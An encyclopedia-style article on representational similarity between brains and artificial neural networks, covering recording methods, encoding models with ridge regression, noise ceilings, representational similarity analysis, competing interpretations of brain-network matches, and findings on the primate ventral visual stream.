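# Representational similarity between brains and artificial neural networks

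## How a network is compared with a brain

Representational similarity between brains and artificial neural networks is the degree to which their internal responses to the same inputs are alike. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected computing units. Training changes the connections until the program does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody programs the network's internal activity directly, but researchers can often use it to predict part of the activity they record from the brain of a person or an animal taking in the same photographs or text. They have found such matches in vision, language, hearing, movement, memory and navigation, but they disagree about what the matches show.

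In this field, a representation is the pattern of activity across many neurons or units that a system produces for an input. The term does not imply that the system uses the pattern for anything. "Brain alignment" loosely refers to any score of the similarity between a network and brain recordings. What a score means depends on how researchers recorded the brain, which part of the network they used, and how they compared the two.

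### What researchers record

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along their fibers. A fine electrode in the tissue records the spikes of single cells with millisecond timing, and electrode arrays can sample from one neuron to several thousand, according to *Functional imaging of the exposed brain*. Vision researchers mostly make these recordings in macaque monkeys. Most studies ignore the fine timing and count the spikes a neuron fires over some tens or hundreds of milliseconds after an image appears (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*). Dividing the response into intervals shorter than about 50 milliseconds adds no significant information about which object was in the image.

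Comparisons with human brains usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. A typical scan has about 100,000 voxels (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Spatial resolution is a few millimeters or better, but the blood response arrives several seconds after the neural activity and lasts several seconds more (*Pre-Operative Functional Mapping in Patients with Brain Tumors by fMRI and MEG*), so the responses to words spoken half a second apart overlap in the signal.

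Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but their spatial resolution is coarse. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* puts it at centimeters to millimeters. MEG is especially poor at locating deep sources.

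Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids much of the blurring by placing electrodes on or in the human cortex. *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery* notes that the method is precise in both space (below a centimeter) and time, but requires surgery and covers only part of the brain. Researchers therefore work with patients who need the electrodes anyway, for instance to monitor seizures. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* estimates that a single clinical contact still registers thousands of neurons, if not hundreds of thousands. A "match with the brain" can thus refer to the firing of one cell over a tenth of a second or to the pooled activity of a block of tissue over several seconds.

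### The ventral stream

Much of the method was developed on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. Signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to area V1 at the back of the head, then to V2, V4 and finally the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The figures below are for the center of gaze and come from *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023). A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing. Ten degrees is about the width of a fist at arm's length.

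| Area | Receptive field | Average delay after the image appears | What typically drives the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1° | about 50 ms | edges at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 2° | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4° | about 70 ms | curved contours |
| IT | about 10° | about 90 ms | faces, bodies and other complex forms |

The last column simplifies how neurons respond. Much of it is based on small sets of images that experimenters designed by hand, and responses in IT look far more mixed when large sets of natural images are used. Most IT neurons respond to many different objects.

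Recognition is difficult because one car can produce endlessly many patterns on the retina as its position, distance, angle and lighting change. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. In a space with one axis for each neuron, the response to any image is a point, and the responses to all the views of one object form a surface. In early visual areas, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By inferior temporal cortex (IT), they are flat and separate enough that a simple weighted sum of spike counts from a few hundred neurons can distinguish one object from another. The ventral stream changes the format of the information from the retina without adding to it, so a comparison with a network has to test that format.

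### Units, layers and objectives

A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer supplies most of the input to the next. In a network that classifies images, the first layer takes in the pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label.

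Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Engineers took this idea from the visual cortex, where neurons with the same selectivity together cover the visual field.

The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the probability the network assigns to the correct label or to the next word. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, in small steps to increase this quantity. In the standard comparison, training uses no brain recordings, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. Any similarity to neurons must therefore come from the network's layout, its objective, its training data, or the comparison procedure.

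### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a laboratory records one IT neuron in a monkey while it views 1,000 images. The researchers then run the same images through a network and record the activations of one layer, which has 4,000 units. This gives them a table with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns for the network, and a single column of 1,000 spike counts for the neuron. Each additional neuron adds a column to the brain's table. The xcorr blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the problem of comparing two such tables, which have the same rows but different columns, with no indication of which columns correspond.

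An encoding model supplies the missing link. It is a fitted mapping, usually linear, that predicts the neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units' activations. The researchers set 200 images aside and fit the weights on the other 800, most often by ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is the table of activations for the 800 images, $y$ the neuron's responses to them, and $w$ the list of weights, one for each unit. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

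Without the penalty the problem has no single answer. There are 4,000 weights to choose and only 800 images to constrain them, so infinitely many choices fit equally well, and most of them fail on new images. The ridge solution has a closed form,

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection*, a tutorial, shows why the added term helps. When units are strongly correlated, some eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$ lie close to zero, and inverting them magnifies any noise in the data. Adding $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue keeps the inversion stable, at the price of pulling all the weights toward zero.

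The researchers choose $\alpha$ by splitting the 800 images again, fitting with a range of values, and keeping the one that predicts best on the part left out. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) applies the method to language and fMRI. It chooses $\alpha$ the same way from values between 0.0001 and 10,000, then tests the final model on scanning runs not used in the fit.

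The researchers then freeze the weights, predict the neuron's responses to the 200 unused images, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses. This correlation is the network's predictivity for that neuron. They repeat the procedure for every neuron and report the median or mean correlation. They may also repeat it for every layer, or decide beforehand which layer corresponds to which brain area. Kar and DiCarlo require that they decide this beforehand for a network to count as a model of brain mechanisms.

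With fMRI, researchers fit a separate regression for each voxel. Because the blood response is slow, they enter each activation several times, at delays of, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. This lets them estimate the timing of each voxel's response from the data.

Researchers use a weighted sum rather than a more flexible mapping because an image's pixels already determine most of what can be predicted about a visual neuron's response to it. With enough data, a flexible enough mapping could predict the response directly from the pixels, without any contribution from the network. A weighted sum can only recombine what the layer has already made explicit, which is the same standard that DiCarlo and colleagues apply to IT. Even with this restriction, Dupré la Tour and colleagues infer from a successful prediction only that some of the information in the features is also present in that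 part of the brain.

### Correcting for noise

When a monkey views the same image twice, a neuron fires a different number of spikes each time. Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data* (2023) lists the causes: spiking is partly random, arousal varies, representations can drift over time, and instruments make errors. An encoding model gives the same prediction for the same image every time, so it cannot predict this variation. Researchers therefore compare its score with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on those data.

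If the raw correlation on the 200 images is 0.5, the model accounts for 25% of the variance in the recorded responses, because the share of variance is the correlation squared. If the neuron's reliability is 0.64, then 64% of the variance repeats when the images do and the rest is noise. A perfect model would capture all of that 64%, so its correlation with the data would be √0.64 = 0.8, which is the ceiling. Dividing the raw correlation by the ceiling gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and squaring that gives 0.39, so the model accounts for 39% of the explainable variance.

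Researchers estimate reliability by presenting the same images more than once. If the responses to two presentations correlate at $\rho$, their average has a reliability of $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts fMRI responses to films, uses this formula for films that each participant watched twice. A correlation of 0.47 between presentations gives the reliability of 0.64 in the example. Averaging ten presentations would raise the reliability to about 0.90 and the same model's raw correlation from 0.5 to about 0.59. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

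Corrected scores can exceed 1 when a voxel is very noisy, because its estimated ceiling is low and a chance result can be higher. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports normalized correlations above 1 for this reason, and its brain maps leave out voxels with a ceiling of 0.35 or less. Researchers also differ on whether to square the normalized correlation. *TRIBE* treats the unsquared value as a percentage of explainable variance, which would turn the 39% above into 62.5%.

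Studies estimate the noise ceiling in different ways. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) derives it from how consistently a voxel responds when the same person sees an image again. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* derives it from the correlation between different people's responses, which excludes anything reliable but specific to one brain. The right choice depends on whether the model is meant to describe a particular individual or a typical one, which Kar and DiCarlo regard as an open question.

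### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way to compare two systems without mapping one onto the other. The method, known as RSA, compares them by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different. Within each system, the researcher measures how far apart the response patterns to each pair of stimuli are. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. This distance is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. The distances fill a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix, with zeros down the diagonal. The researcher then correlates the two systems' tables.

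For example, four neurons might fire 8, 6, 2 and 4 spikes in response to an image of a cat, 6, 8, 4 and 2 to a dog, and 2, 6, 8 and 4 to a truck. The cat and dog patterns have a correlation of 0.6, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The dissimilarities for the other two pairs are calculated the same way.

| Four neurons | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
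| Truck | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

A network layer with three units has activations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the cat, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 for the dog, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the truck.

| Three units | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Truck | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each table holds three distinct numbers off the diagonal: 0.4, 1.8 and 1.0 for the neurons, and 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5 for the units. They correlate at 0.96, even though one system has four channels and the other three, and one produces spike counts and the other abstract numbers. Three pairs are far too few for the correlation to be meaningful, but 100 images give 4,950 pairs. Because RSA doesn't require matching channels, it can also compare a monkey with a person, or fMRI with MEG. According to xcorr, RSA became the usual score in human neuroscience, while researchers who record single cells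 settled on regression.

Regression uses only the network activity that helps predict brain activity, so a layer can contain much that the brain area lacks without lowering its score. RSA does not depend on which neuron or unit produces each response, so two systems can match perfectly even if no single unit responds like any single neuron. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, are insensitive to other differences.

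## Four views of what the match shows

Networks that were not trained on brain recordings can still score well on both regression and RSA, and researchers interpret this in four main ways. On the shared-task view, networks optimized for the brain's tasks come to compute like the brain. On the universal-convergence view, capable systems of any kind arrive at the same representation of the world. On the weak-evidence view, good prediction shows little about shared computation. On the instrument view, networks are useful predictors and experimental tools whether or not they work like the brain. A researcher can hold different views about different parts of the brain.

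### The shared-task view

The best-known proponents are the neuroscientists Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and Martin Schrimpf. They train a network on a task an animal also has to perform, such as recognizing objects, and then compare the network's layers with the animal's brain. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) recount in *Contravariance Theory* that networks that did better at such tasks also predicted neural activity better, although they had not been trained on neural data. Schrimpf and colleagues built Brain-Score, a public ranking meant to rate how closely a network resembles the brain's mechanisms for object recognition.

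The main argument for reading the match this way is the contravariance principle, which the philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins describe in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. In their example, a great variety of networks could tell apart two simple geometric shapes on a plain gray background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Primates also recognize objects in natural scenes, so a network that passes the harder test is more likely to resemble them.

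Cao and Yamins add a "no-miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the idea that successful theories are roughly true. A network trained only on labeled photographs predicts the responses of neurons in V4 and IT, and they argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the task and the layered architecture had nothing to do with it. They compare the case to the discovery of the structure of DNA, where the observed X-ray pattern would have been very unlikely if the molecule had not resembled the proposed model. The argument requires that neurons be hard to predict, and as evidence Cao and Yamins cite controls that all predicted less well, including untrained networks, shallower networks, and idealized models with perfect information about each object's category.

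How much the principle proves depends on what "harder" means. Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A cannot have more solutions than B, which they concede is a tautology. This doesn't establish that the remaining solutions are similar. A hard task could have only two solutions, and those could be very different from each other. We would need experiments or a separate proof to determine whether the solutions to a hard task are similar.

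The principle also assumes a fixed type and size of network. A larger network has more ways to do the same task, so Cao and Yamins expect the approach to work best with networks just large enough to succeed. The principle further assumes that the task shaped the brain. If a brain area's form results from an evolutionary accident or a limit on how tissue develops, there is no reason to expect a network trained on the task to resemble it. Cao and Yamins accept these conditions and present the principle as a heuristic.

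Yamins and Nayebi have since tried to turn the heuristic into mathematics. They measure a task's difficulty by how many units in a layer it forces any successful network to use. In a network that sets negative sums to zero, a unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero for some of the task's inputs and the next layer draws on its output. Now suppose that a linear map takes one network's representation to the other's at two successive layers. Each used unit puts a kink in the next layer's response at the point where its sum crosses zero. A linear map that preserves all the information cannot remove a kink, so every kink in one network needs a counterpart in the other. Single units must therefore match one to one, up to a scaling factor:

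$$\text{share of units matched} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $m$ is the number of units in the layer that the task requires, and $d$ is the total number. If a task requires 600 of a layer's 800 units, at least three quarters of them have a partner in the other network.

A second theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at a late layer and have no redundant units in earlier layers, the earlier layers match too, except for a set of weight settings so small that a random choice would never hit it. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks and brains probably must converge when they are minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

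That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which compare one artificial network with another. Applying them to a brain requires assuming that its circuits contain little redundancy and that learning does not favor the exceptional settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave both assumptions for future work. The second theorem also starts from a linear match at a late layer. Equal performance does not guarantee this match, because two networks can each label 90% of images correctly and fail on different ones. When the late match is imperfect, the error can grow at each earlier layer. If it doubled at each of five layers, it would be 32 times as large, and the guarantee weakens with the square of the error. Nobody has yet calculated these growth factors for standard networks.

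The experimental evidence is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. As the principle predicts, separately trained copies developed more similar activity over time when the task was harder, even though their weights became less similar. For vision, *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) reports that with newer architectures, better task performance no longer goes with better predictions of neural firing. Agreement has even declined when the comparison accounts for the order of the visual areas.

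Defenders can reply that labeling photographs is not quite the animal's task, or that the newer networks are too large for it. Either may be true, but unless researchers say in advance which task and network size should produce a match, they can explain away any failure.

Doerig and colleagues work in the same tradition but defend it on different grounds. They follow the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a research program has a core that its members do not test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do test. The core of this program is the claim that artificial neural networks, defined by their architecture, inputs, objective and learning rule, are the best means of understanding how brains compute. When a network misclassifies an image after a change to the pixels that no person would notice, one hypothesis in the belt has failed. Similarly, when a planet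 strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before doubting Newton's theory.

Lakatos judged a research program by whether it kept producing new predictions that turned out to be right. As an example, Doerig and colleagues cite a study by Bao and colleagues, who took the main dimensions of variation in a network's late layers and found that IT cells responded along them, even in stretches of IT where nobody had found a clear pattern before. But if the program's core can survive the failure of any single network, the success of a single network is only weak evidence for it.

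### The universal-convergence view

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever kind of data they learned from. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog, for example, both reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on images were aligned with networks trained to predict text. According to Yamins and Nayebi, similarities in data, architecture or objective do not obviously explain the degree of alignment.

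The Platonic hypothesis differs from contravariance mainly in that it does not require a shared task. Contravariance applies to two solutions of one task, so it gives no reason to expect a network trained only on text to match the visual cortex, which solves a different problem. The Platonic hypothesis does give a reason, provided that a brain counts as another capable system learning about the same world. Yamins and Nayebi regard the two ideas as compatible. They expect much weaker alignment between systems with different tasks than between systems with the same one, and they note that the Platonic hypothesis still rests mostly on observation.

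Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes a 2024 study in which the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team found that different networks' activity can resemble both one another's and the brain's. They called this "universality of representation". Agreement among networks trained on the same task would fit the shared-task view just as well, so comparisons in which the tasks differ are more informative.

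### The weak-evidence view

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin object to the reasoning behind many published claims. They reconstruct it as follows: if a model correlates with human behavior or brain data, it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore, it does what humans do. The steps are valid, but the first premise is false because very different mechanisms can produce the same output, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin's example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. You can use one clock to predict the time shown on the other, but opening it won't show you how the other works.

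The premise is plausible only in reverse, since a model that does what brains do should correlate with brain data. Inferring a shared mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin also notice that researchers apply the premise selectively. If correlation implied likeness, a model that plainly differed from people could not correlate with them. Yet when an imperceptible change to a picture makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers still accept both the correlation and the claim of likeness, and say that the network needs better training.

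This is correct about logical proof, but scientists usually ask for less than proof. The conclusion of the no-miracles argument is only that likeness is probable, and Guest and Martin say that they do not advocate deductive rules for inductive problems. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often a network that works differently from the brain would score just as well. Suppose the probability of likeness is 50% before the test, and a network that is like the brain has a 90% chance of a high score. A high score raises the probability of likeness to 95% if an unlike network would reach that score only 5% of the time, but only to 60% if an unlike network would reach it 60% of the time. Guest and Martin reply that probabilistic arguments also need an explicit account of how the model relates to the brain, and nobody can estimate these percentages without one.

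The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors argue that networks unlike the brain can score well quite easily. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) criticizes tests that give a network a single score averaged over images that differ in many ways, such as category, size, position and background. Such a score cannot show which feature of the images made the predictions succeed. The network may be using a feature that the brain ignores but that happens to accompany the one the brain uses.

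Their main example is an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to photographs from a study of macaque IT. The patch's position indicated the object's category, and a network trained on these images learned to classify them by the patch. The experimenters then compared the network with macaque IT using RSA. When they placed the patches far apart for categories that were far apart in IT, the network's score approached that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. The score was lower with other arrangements. When they used regression instead, the arrangement made no difference, but predictivity was much higher with the patches than without them.

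The experimenters needed to know the distances in IT to arrange the patches this way. Their result proves that a network can score well for the wrong reason, but it doesn't show how often ordinary networks do. Bowers and colleagues suspect that reliance on texture is a common case. People identify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. In normal photographs cat shapes come with cat fur, so units that respond to texture could predict neurons that respond to shape. Researchers would need images that separate shape from texture to find out.

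Bowers and colleagues also considered the data too limited for strong claims. At the time, Brain-Score's rating for IT was based on five studies with three monkeys in total, and networks' scores on its two V1 tests correlated at only 0.42.

The journal published replies alongside the article. In one, Schrimpf and several co-authors objected that the critics disputed the leading models without offering alternatives and avoided the public benchmarks. The critics had named some alternatives, including recognition-by-components, a 1980s theory that people identify an object from the arrangement of its simple parts. The theory accounts for a range of psychological experiments, but it cannot take a photograph as input, so it cannot be scored on a benchmark like Brain-Score. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a serious model of vision has to work on images.

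Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, treated the networks as a way to state many different hypotheses about how the brain computes. On this view, a network's failure refutes one hypothesis but not the use of networks to state others. Doerig and colleagues make a similar argument. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise thought these networks might provide a general modeling framework for psychology, covering human representations broadly as well as individual phenomena.

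Other replies conceded more. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agreed that networks often fail to capture known constraints on perception. They proposed choosing stimuli and tasks closer to the problems that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene or preparing a skilled action. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, reported that the gap between human and network strategies is widening as networks become larger and more accurate. Contravariance predicts that this gap should narrow if labeling objects is the task that brains and networks share.

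In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and the other critics agreed that deep networks will play an important role in modeling vision and denied ever calling for abandoning them. They still insisted that a model can be worth having even if it does not take images as input, and that modelers should aim to explain rather than predict.

### The instrument view

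A person who owns the digital clock can know when the clockwork one will strike, which is enough for many purposes. A network that predicts how neurons respond can be useful in the same way. Engineers still plot the paths of spacecraft with Newton's laws, although physicists now explain gravity with general relativity.

The biological differences are large. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in the same article that nervous systems are not wired like the simple logical units from which artificial networks descend. The neuroscientist Jenelle Feather nevertheless thinks researchers can now use these models to learn something new about the brain. Feather also considers them closer to parts of a real brain than any earlier model, so Feather's position only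 partly fits the instrument view.

Researchers can test a network on far more images than they could show a monkey, delete any of its connections and read out every unit. Doerig and colleagues note that researchers have also used networks to design images that activate chosen neurons more strongly than natural images do. Researchers can use these images to control a neuron without knowing why they work.

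The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that gaining predictive accuracy can mean losing understanding, because the models that predict best tend to be the hardest to understand. A network used as a predictive instrument is also reliable only under the conditions in which somebody has tested it. If it relies on texture to predict the responses of shape-selective neurons, its predictions will fail when the textures change. Users who have no idea how the network resembles the brain cannot tell beforehand where it will fail.

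### Where the views part

Under all four views, a good network can score well on ordinary photographs, so another high score does little to decide between them. The views differ on results from unusual stimuli, on comparisons between systems with different tasks, and on what a successful prediction explains. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that people who think networks explain vision can accept that the explanation is incomplete. Some entries in the table state what a view implies, because not every proponent has addressed every question.

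| Question | Shared-task | Universal-convergence | Weak-evidence | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the match? | A hard task that both systems solve, given a similar architecture | The structure of the world, which any capable system picks up | Often features that merely accompany those the brain uses, or the way the score is calculated | Any of these; the answer matters only for knowing when predictions will fail |
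| What do scores measure? | Likeness of computation, if the task and stimuli are demanding enough | How near a system is to the common representation | Overlap in information, which very different mechanisms can produce | Accuracy on stimuli like those already tested |
| Do models survive intervention? | Yes: images designed with the network should drive neurons as predicted | Largely, where the images vary in ways that matter in the real world | Often not, once an experiment separates features that normally occur together | Sometimes; each use needs its own check |
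| Do representations converge? | Yes, among systems that solve the same hard task | Yes, across tasks, senses and species, and more so as capability grows | Not shown; shared data and lenient measures can look like convergence | No expectation either way |
| Does prediction explain? | In part: the task accounts for why neurons respond as they do | In part: the world accounts for it, more than any one task | No; that takes controlled experiments that test hypotheses | No, and a useful model doesn't have to |

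## Visual cortex and what makes a network match it

Modern comparisons between networks and brains began with the ventral stream, which still provides most of the support for the shared-task view. Before 2014, neuroscientists designed their models of inferior temporal cortex (IT) largely by hand. Many of the settings in the best-known model, HMAX, were based on measurements of the visual cortex, but HMAX did not group objects into categories the way IT does.

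### The founding results

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, searched thousands of convolutional network designs for ones that categorized objects well, and only afterwards compared them with neural recordings. Their test images showed 64 objects from eight categories, in varying positions, sizes and orientations, against unrelated natural backgrounds. Monkeys viewed these images while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT.

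The better a network categorized objects, the better a weighted sum of its units predicted the IT responses. The top layer of the best network accounted for about half of the explainable variance in IT, and an intermediate layer predicted V4 well. Although this network had not been trained on neural data, it predicted the neurons better than a network trained directly to do so, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They take this to imply that object classification is a guiding principle of the visual system. The amount of training data may also have contributed, since a few thousand recorded responses are very little for training a deep network, while labeled photographs number in the millions.

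*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with fMRI from human IT and single-cell recordings from monkey IT. The humans saw 96 photographs of isolated objects, and the monkeys saw 92 of them. Most of the older models captured a small part of IT's geometry, but none of the models trained without labels separated animate from inanimate things as clearly as IT does, or grouped human faces with animal faces that look very different.

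The deep convolutional network in the comparison was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. Its similarity to human IT increased from layer to layer, and the last layers came close to the noise ceiling without reaching it. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then used the network's features to build three detectors, for animate things, faces and bodies, and weighted these detectors and the network's layers to fit human IT. This combination reached the ceiling on images not used for the fitting. The same procedure did not bring the older models to the ceiling. Training on object labels had apparently given the network the right features, but not in the proportions found in IT.

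They concluded that explaining IT requires training with category labels. But the deep network also differed from most of the other models in depth, size and amount of training data, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the labels.

In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven compared the order of a network's layers with the order of the visual areas. They used fMRI data from people viewing natural photographs to find which layer best predicted each voxel. Early layers best predicted voxels in V1, and deeper layers best predicted those further along the ventral stream.

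This ordering depends on what the network has learned. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared recordings from macaque V1 and V4 with networks that had the same architecture but had learned different tasks. For most tasks, V4 corresponded to a later layer than V1. The two areas corresponded to the same layer when the network had random weights or had learned to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points.

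St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted responses accurately without developing a hierarchy across the areas. So although deeper layers tend to match later visual areas in networks trained on suitable tasks, accurate prediction does not establish that a model computes in the same order as the brain.

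### What the layout contributes

If training on a task makes networks resemble the brain, untrained networks should match it poorly. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), Katherine Storrs and colleagues tested this by using RSA to compare trained and untrained versions of nine architectures with human IT. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than the untrained ones. Reweighting each network's features and layers to fit IT then improved the match by another 124%. After training and reweighting, all nine architectures matched IT equally well.

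Storrs and colleagues tested the refitted networks on new images and new people, so overfitting does not explain the gain from refitting. The gain repeats the 2014 finding that training on object recognition produces useful features in the wrong proportions. The same networks also explained V1 when they were reweighted to favor the earlier layers. All nine architectures were deep feedforward hierarchies of filters that each cover a small patch of the image, and Storrs and colleagues suspect these shared properties matter more than the differences between the architectures.

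Part of a network's match to visual cortex is present before training. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and measured how well they predicted V1, V2, V4 and IT. With random weights, fully convolutional networks scored high and vision transformers scored much lower. A transformer divides the image into patches and learns which ones to combine, with few built-in assumptions about which parts of an image belong together. Vision transformers caught up when given enough training data. The architecture of a convolutional network therefore provides part of the match that other networks can learn from images.

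This convergence fits the shared-task view, since contravariance predicts it. But refitting more than doubles the match by reweighting features, so quite different networks could reach similar scores. That makes the convergence weaker evidence for the view.

### Learning without labels

Animals learn to see without a million labeled images, so training with labels was an unconvincing model of how vision develops. In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues tested networks trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels. The network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance cropped or recolored, and training pushes it to respond similarly to the two and differently to other photographs. The best of these networks predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and IT at least as well as networks trained with labels did. Networks trained on video from cameras worn by young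 children also did fairly well.

The result overturned the 2014 conclusion that only supervised networks could explain IT, which had been based on much weaker unsupervised models. If naming objects is one of several objectives that lead to the same score, the shared-task view has to define the brain's task more broadly, for example as forming representations that remain stable while an object's appearance changes. That is plausible for vision, but a broader task excludes fewer solutions, which weakens the argument from contravariance.

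Gokce and Schrimpf found that the training objective mostly affects how quickly a network approaches its final alignment score. To reach the same alignment, a small vision transformer needed many more training steps with labels than with either of two self-supervised methods, which derive the training signal from the images themselves. The objective made little difference for a convolutional network. All the combinations of network and objective leveled off at about the same score.

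### Recurrence and the timing of responses

In most image networks, signals travel only forward, from the pixels to the output. The visual cortex also has many connections within areas and from later areas back to earlier ones. In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues tested whether this recurrence matters for recognizing objects. They collected images that primates recognized but a feedforward network got wrong, along with control images that both recognized. Signals identifying the object appeared in monkey IT about 30 milliseconds later for the difficult images than for the controls. Feedforward networks also predicted the later part of the IT response less accurately than the early part.

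The delay would be expected if feedback kept processing images that a single forward pass could not resolve. But many standard comparisons average each neuron's response over time, which hides the delay. This may be why recurrence helps so little in large surveys. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the ventral stream, had an advantage when training images were scarce but lost it as they became plentiful.

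Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, found a difference that recurrence alone does not remove. The experiment used the motion aftereffect, in which watching steady movement shifts the perceived position of a stationary object, though its position on the retina stays the same. In macaque IT, the position decoded from the neurons shifted opposite to the earlier motion, matching the direction human observers report. Feedforward, recurrent and video networks all encoded the object's position accurately, but none showed the shift. Similar shifts appeared when Kar applied the changes measured in IT during adaptation to the networks' features. The networks evidently lacked a dependence on recent history, which a test with unrelated still photographs would not detect.

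### Training images

Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with fMRI from human visual cortex. With so many networks, they could compare ones that differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well when other factors were held constant, and so did networks trained with different objectives. The set of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many networks with visibly different representations still had similar scores, and Conwell and colleagues suspected that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible to distinguish them.

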